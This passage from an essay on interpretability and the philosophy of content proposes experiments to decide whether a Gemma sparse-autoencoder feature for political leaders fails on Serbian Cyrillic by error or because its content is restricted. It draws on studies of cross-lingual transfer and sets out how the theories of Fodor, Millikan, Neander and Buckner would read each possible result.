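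It takes far fewer sentences to tell whether a feature is unreliable in Cyrillic or never fires there. A feature that misses 35% of the time, independently on each sentence, would miss ten in a row about three times in 100,000. Ten straight misses would therefore be good evidence of a boundary, even after a search through all 555 features. If the feature missed 50 in a row, its true firing rate would probably be below 6%.

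The researcher also needs unrelated Cyrillic sentences for comparison. The average feature at layer 53 fires on 3.7% of those, so a feature that fires on 2 of 50 sentences about leaders (4%) may not be responding to leaders.

### Looking at the whole sentence

The next step is to measure feature 3041's score at every token, including scores below the threshold, because the feature may have fired at "Ху" but no longer been active at the full stop. The Cyrillic version has more tokens, so the feature has more chances to fire by accident, which is another reason to measure unrelated sentences in the same way.

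A feature's scores below the threshold can show whether it still carries information when it doesn't fire. An experimenter could pair every Cyrillic text about a leader with every Cyrillic text about something else, count how often the text about a leader scores higher, and repeat the test in Latin script. A result of 50% would be no better than chance. If the result were 95% in Latin script and 93% in Cyrillic, the feature's direction would distinguish leaders from other subjects almost equally well in both scripts, and the gap in firing would mostly come from the autoencoder's threshold.

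A researcher should also test Gemma's comprehension of the sentences, for example by having it translate them and describe the people in them. Comprehension and recall of facts about those people may need separate tests. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports that transfer between scripts was weak only on a benchmark that requires factual recall, and not on two that mainly require reasoning. The sentence about Hu requires recall, because it gives a surname but doesn't mention that Hu was president.

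Some test sentences should state the person's office, and others should give only a name. If feature 3041 fires on Cyrillic text when the sentence states the office but not when it gives only the name, the model probably doesn't link "Ху" to its stored information about Hu. That failure would occur before layer 53 and would not be a reason to narrow the feature's content.

A researcher could test whether another feature fires in place of feature 3041 by looking for features that fire on Cyrillic texts about leaders but not on the Latin versions or on unrelated Cyrillic texts. With 16,384 candidates, some would pass by chance, so the researcher should search with half the sentences and confirm the result with the rest. Finding a real substitute would make it much more plausible that feature 3041 has restricted content, since the model would have divided the subject between two features.

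### Spellings the model has rarely met

Unfamiliar spellings would show whether a feature responds to a fixed list of words or to something more open-ended. Fodor's defence of asymmetric dependence requires the latter. One could misspell "predsednik", or replace some Cyrillic letters in "председник" with Latin letters that look the same but produce different tokens. One could also write Serbian in Greek letters by an invented rule, or English in Cyrillic letters.

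English written in Cyrillic letters is an especially informative test because it changes the script but keeps the language. Suppose feature 3041 fires on this text, on Russian and on Latin-script Serbian, but never on Serbian Cyrillic. Neither the language nor the script alone would explain the exception, and a processing fault would be a better guess than content that oddly excludes Serbian Cyrillic.

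If a feature doesn't activate on a word spelled in an invented alphabet, the result is informative only if the model can read that alphabet. A prompt could explain the alphabet, and a translation test would show whether the model had learned it.

Verma and colleagues also found little overlap between romanized and ordinary text in Gemma-2-2B, but only among units that track languages, so the result doesn't predict what a feature for political leaders would do.

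### Blocking a route and switching the feature on

To apply Fodor's theory, a researcher could find the earlier neurons or attention heads that make feature 3041 fire on English text, replace their activity with their average activity on unrelated English text, and check whether the feature still fires on Russian and Serbian text. The researcher would then repeat the test for each of the other forms.

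If blocking the English route stops the feature in every language, but blocking the Russian route doesn't affect English, the link from English is basic. If each block affects only its own language, the languages have separate routes. If each block affects all the languages, they share a route.

A block can also do general damage, so the experiment needs a control. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used one in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*. They trained small bilingual models on English and one of 15 other languages, then identified neurons that mattered for English grammar. Switching these off reduced accuracy on a grammar test by up to 3%, compared with less than 1% for the same number of random neurons.

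Switching feature 3041 on in Cyrillic text is the experiment that matters most on Millikan's theory. It requires whole passages because Karne measured the feature at the final full stop, so any benefit would appear in the model's predictions of the next sentence. The results should be compared with those of an equally large change in a random direction, and with those of the same change in passages about the weather, where it shouldn't improve the predictions.

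### Training on controlled text

None of these tests shows how training shaped the feature. A more direct experiment would train small models on three collections of English, Russian and Serbian text. One collection would include Serbian Cyrillic texts about leaders, another would leave them out, and the third would leave out the same amount of other Serbian Cyrillic text instead. If the model trained without the texts about leaders still had a feature that fired on leaders in Serbian Cyrillic, it must have extended the concept to a form that was absent from its training data.

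The closest published experiments test whether facts carry over. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They added each fact to the training text a chosen number of times in each of two languages. Then they estimated how much a mention in language B helps the model answer in language A, compared with a mention in A itself:

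score = 100 × β_B / β_A

Here β_A and β_B are the gains in accuracy per mention in each language. A score of 100% means that it doesn't matter which language the model read the fact in, and 0% means that nothing carries over from one language to the other. The overall score is the average of the two directions.

In the experiment most like digraphia, both languages were English. The second copy had the same words, cut into tokens in the same places, but every token had a different number. These are results for models with 360 million parameters:

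| Training text | How the forms are related | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English | no shared tokens | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English | matching tokens share 20% of their starting vectors | 8.6% |
| Two copies of English | matching tokens share 50% of their starting vectors | 82.7% |
| Two copies of English | starting vectors identical at first, then free to change | 78.6% |
| English and Russian | ordinary text | 1.9% |
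| English and Russian | Russian words replaced by English equivalents | 23.3% |
| English and Arabic | ordinary text | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | Arabic in Latin letters | −0.3% |

The small negative scores are effectively zero, so a model can learn the same language twice and hardly connect the two copies. A model with 7 billion parameters did no better, at −1.5%. The two sets of starting vectors had similar overall structures, but matching tokens didn't have similar vectors. If such a model had features for political leaders, it would probably have separate ones for each copy. We can't assume that a network will form general features just because two written forms have the same meaning.

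Gemma evidently connects the two Serbian scripts, since about 84% of its active features stay active when the script changes. Real text contains links that the copied English lacked, such as shared numerals, Latin-script brand names in Cyrillic articles, and pages that use both alphabets. Even with shared features, a model could recognise that a Cyrillic text is about a president without being able to recall, in Cyrillic, a fact it had learned from Latin-script text.

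*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* supports this distinction. Small models trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, still developed shared representations across the languages. But the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble. An experiment on Serbian should therefore include a tokenizer that splits words at the same places in both scripts.

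The experiment should also vary how common Cyrillic is. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained models on two copies of English in different proportions. The average similarity between the starting vectors of matching tokens was 0.02 when the copies were equally common and 0.28 when one copy made up 90% of the text, on a scale where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The similarity between the weight changes computed from equivalent texts also rose, from 0.07 to 0.53.

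This complicates Karne's preferred explanation, that features miss Serbian Cyrillic because it is rare. Rarity leaves the model less text to learn from, but it may also lead the model to reuse what it learned from a more common form. Schäfer and colleagues could not establish that imbalance has this effect for real languages. Training otherwise identical models with 5%, 20% and 50% of their Serbian text in Cyrillic would show which influence is stronger.

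Another cause may be that people use each script for different subjects. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 2 million parameters on facts in invented languages. The models answered almost perfectly in the language in which they had learned a fact, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. The models developed separate representations when the language was easy to recognise and when it helped to predict the answer. Facts carried over less well when one language was in capitals and the other in lower case, which resembles a change of script, than when both were in lower case.

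Serbian's two scripts are easy to tell apart. If officials write mostly in Cyrillic and other people mostly in Latin letters, the script also helps predict whether a text is about government. On this account, a model should be more likely to form separate features for political subjects than for cooking. A researcher could test this by assigning scripts to Serbian texts at random, so that the script no longer predicts the subject.

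These studies disagree on whether a shared alphabet is enough. Issam and colleagues retrained their models with seven languages converted to Latin letters, which gave those languages more influence on the models' English grammar, mostly for the better. But in the experiment by Gaber and colleagues, rewriting Arabic in Latin letters did not help with facts. Either result would be a risky basis for predicting how a feature for a subject behaves.

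### More training in Cyrillic

To apply Buckner's theory, a researcher could train Gemma further on Serbian Cyrillic, once with texts about leaders and once without. If the same feature began to fire on leaders in Cyrillic after training without those texts, it may have failed to fire before only because the model read Cyrillic poorly. That would strongly support general content. If the feature extended to Cyrillic only when training included texts about leaders, the extra training might have given it a new response. A separate feature for the Cyrillic texts would again favour restricted content.

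Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, did something similar with facts. They continued training an English model on Persian text after removing information about the subjects of 500 facts. The model then had to choose the correct answer from five similar ones:

| Persian text used in training | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
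| Full collection | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2% |
| Sentences with both the subject and the answer removed | 40.0% |
| All sentences that mention the subject removed | 32.4% |

The full collection raised accuracy by 20.6 points. Removing every mention of the subjects left only 6.4 points of that gain, which suggests that little of the model's English knowledge carried over. Removing text at random showed that the smaller gain wasn't simply due to having less text.

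Removing a concept from the training data is harder than removing a name, because texts about leaders don't always include words like "president". Sentences that contain both the subject and the answer were evidently not the only source of the facts, so a researcher would have to use a classifier to find and remove whole passages, then check a sample of the remaining text by hand for any it missed.

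Further runs should add the same amount of Russian or of Serbian in Latin script, to test whether Cyrillic Serbian in particular makes the difference. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025), instruction training in English, Spanish and French helped little with languages in other scripts. Russian might help more, because it is also written in Cyrillic. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that recall of facts in Ukrainian rose quickly and closely followed recall in Russian during training.

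The researcher also has to identify the same feature before and after the extra training, which is difficult if each version of the model has its own sparse autoencoder. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) avoids this problem with a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for several saved versions of a model. The crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each version, so researchers can see when a feature appears, changes or disappears.

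In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, many early features belonged to one language, and features shared by several languages became more common later. One feature for bosses responded to "chief", the Spanish "jefe" and the corresponding Hindi word, even though Hindi has a different script. But Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of the most important grammar features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share concerned punctuation or brackets.

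A crosscoder could show whether feature 3041 itself extended to Cyrillic. But it lets a feature's direction differ between versions of the model, so it might treat an old feature and a new one as the same feature. The researcher should also check whether the original direction still distinguishes texts about leaders after the extra training.

### What each theory would conclude

Suppose researchers completed all these experiments and also knew what the feature did throughout Gemma's training. The table below gives the interpretation of some possible results under each of five theories. "Firing" means firing on Serbian Cyrillic texts about leaders. In the first four rows, assume that firing improved predictions during training and that more training would make firing more frequent.

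| Result | Best match | Fodor | Millikan | Neander | Buckner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on 65%, through a route shared by all forms | general | general | general | general | general |
| Fires on 65%, but each form has a separate route | general | no content | general | general | general |
| Fires on 65%, but all forms depend on the English route | general | English only | general | general | general |
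| Fires on 20%, through a shared route | restricted | general | general | general | general |
| Never fired, but firing would help and more training would produce it | restricted | undecided | general | restricted | general |
| Training suppressed firing because it made predictions worse, and more training would keep it suppressed | restricted | undecided | restricted | restricted | restricted |

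The entries for best match use the break-even rate of about 48% for the average feature at layer 53. The entries for Fodor are based only on causes outside the model. "Undecided" means both contents meet Fodor's conditions.

In the first row, if feature 3041 fires on most Cyrillic texts about leaders through the same route as for other texts, and firing helps the model, all five theories imply that its content is general and that its failure to fire on the sentence about Hu was an error. In the last row, four theories imply that the content is restricted, and Fodor's doesn't settle it. When the feature fires on 65% of the texts, the theories disagree only because Fodor's takes the route into account. The average feature fires about that often, so for many features the choice between the other four theories may not matter.

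More experiments wouldn't settle the disagreement in the fifth row. The theorists already agree on what the feature did in training, what it does now and what it would do after more training, but they disagree about which of these facts determines its content. Joshi and colleagues compare hypotheses that the available tests can't separate to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them. A new experiment could separate general from restricted content in the same way if the two predicted different behaviour, but in this row they predict the same behaviour.

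Egan would choose between the contents based on the purpose of the explanation, and Bergman could accept both. Neither view predicts a different measurement.

Running the extra training wouldn't end the dispute either. Once the feature fired on leaders in Cyrillic and this helped the model, its content would be general from then on under Neander's theory. Under Buckner's theory, its content would have been general all along. The two theories would then assign the same content to the retrained feature, but they would still differ on whether the original feature had made a mistake.
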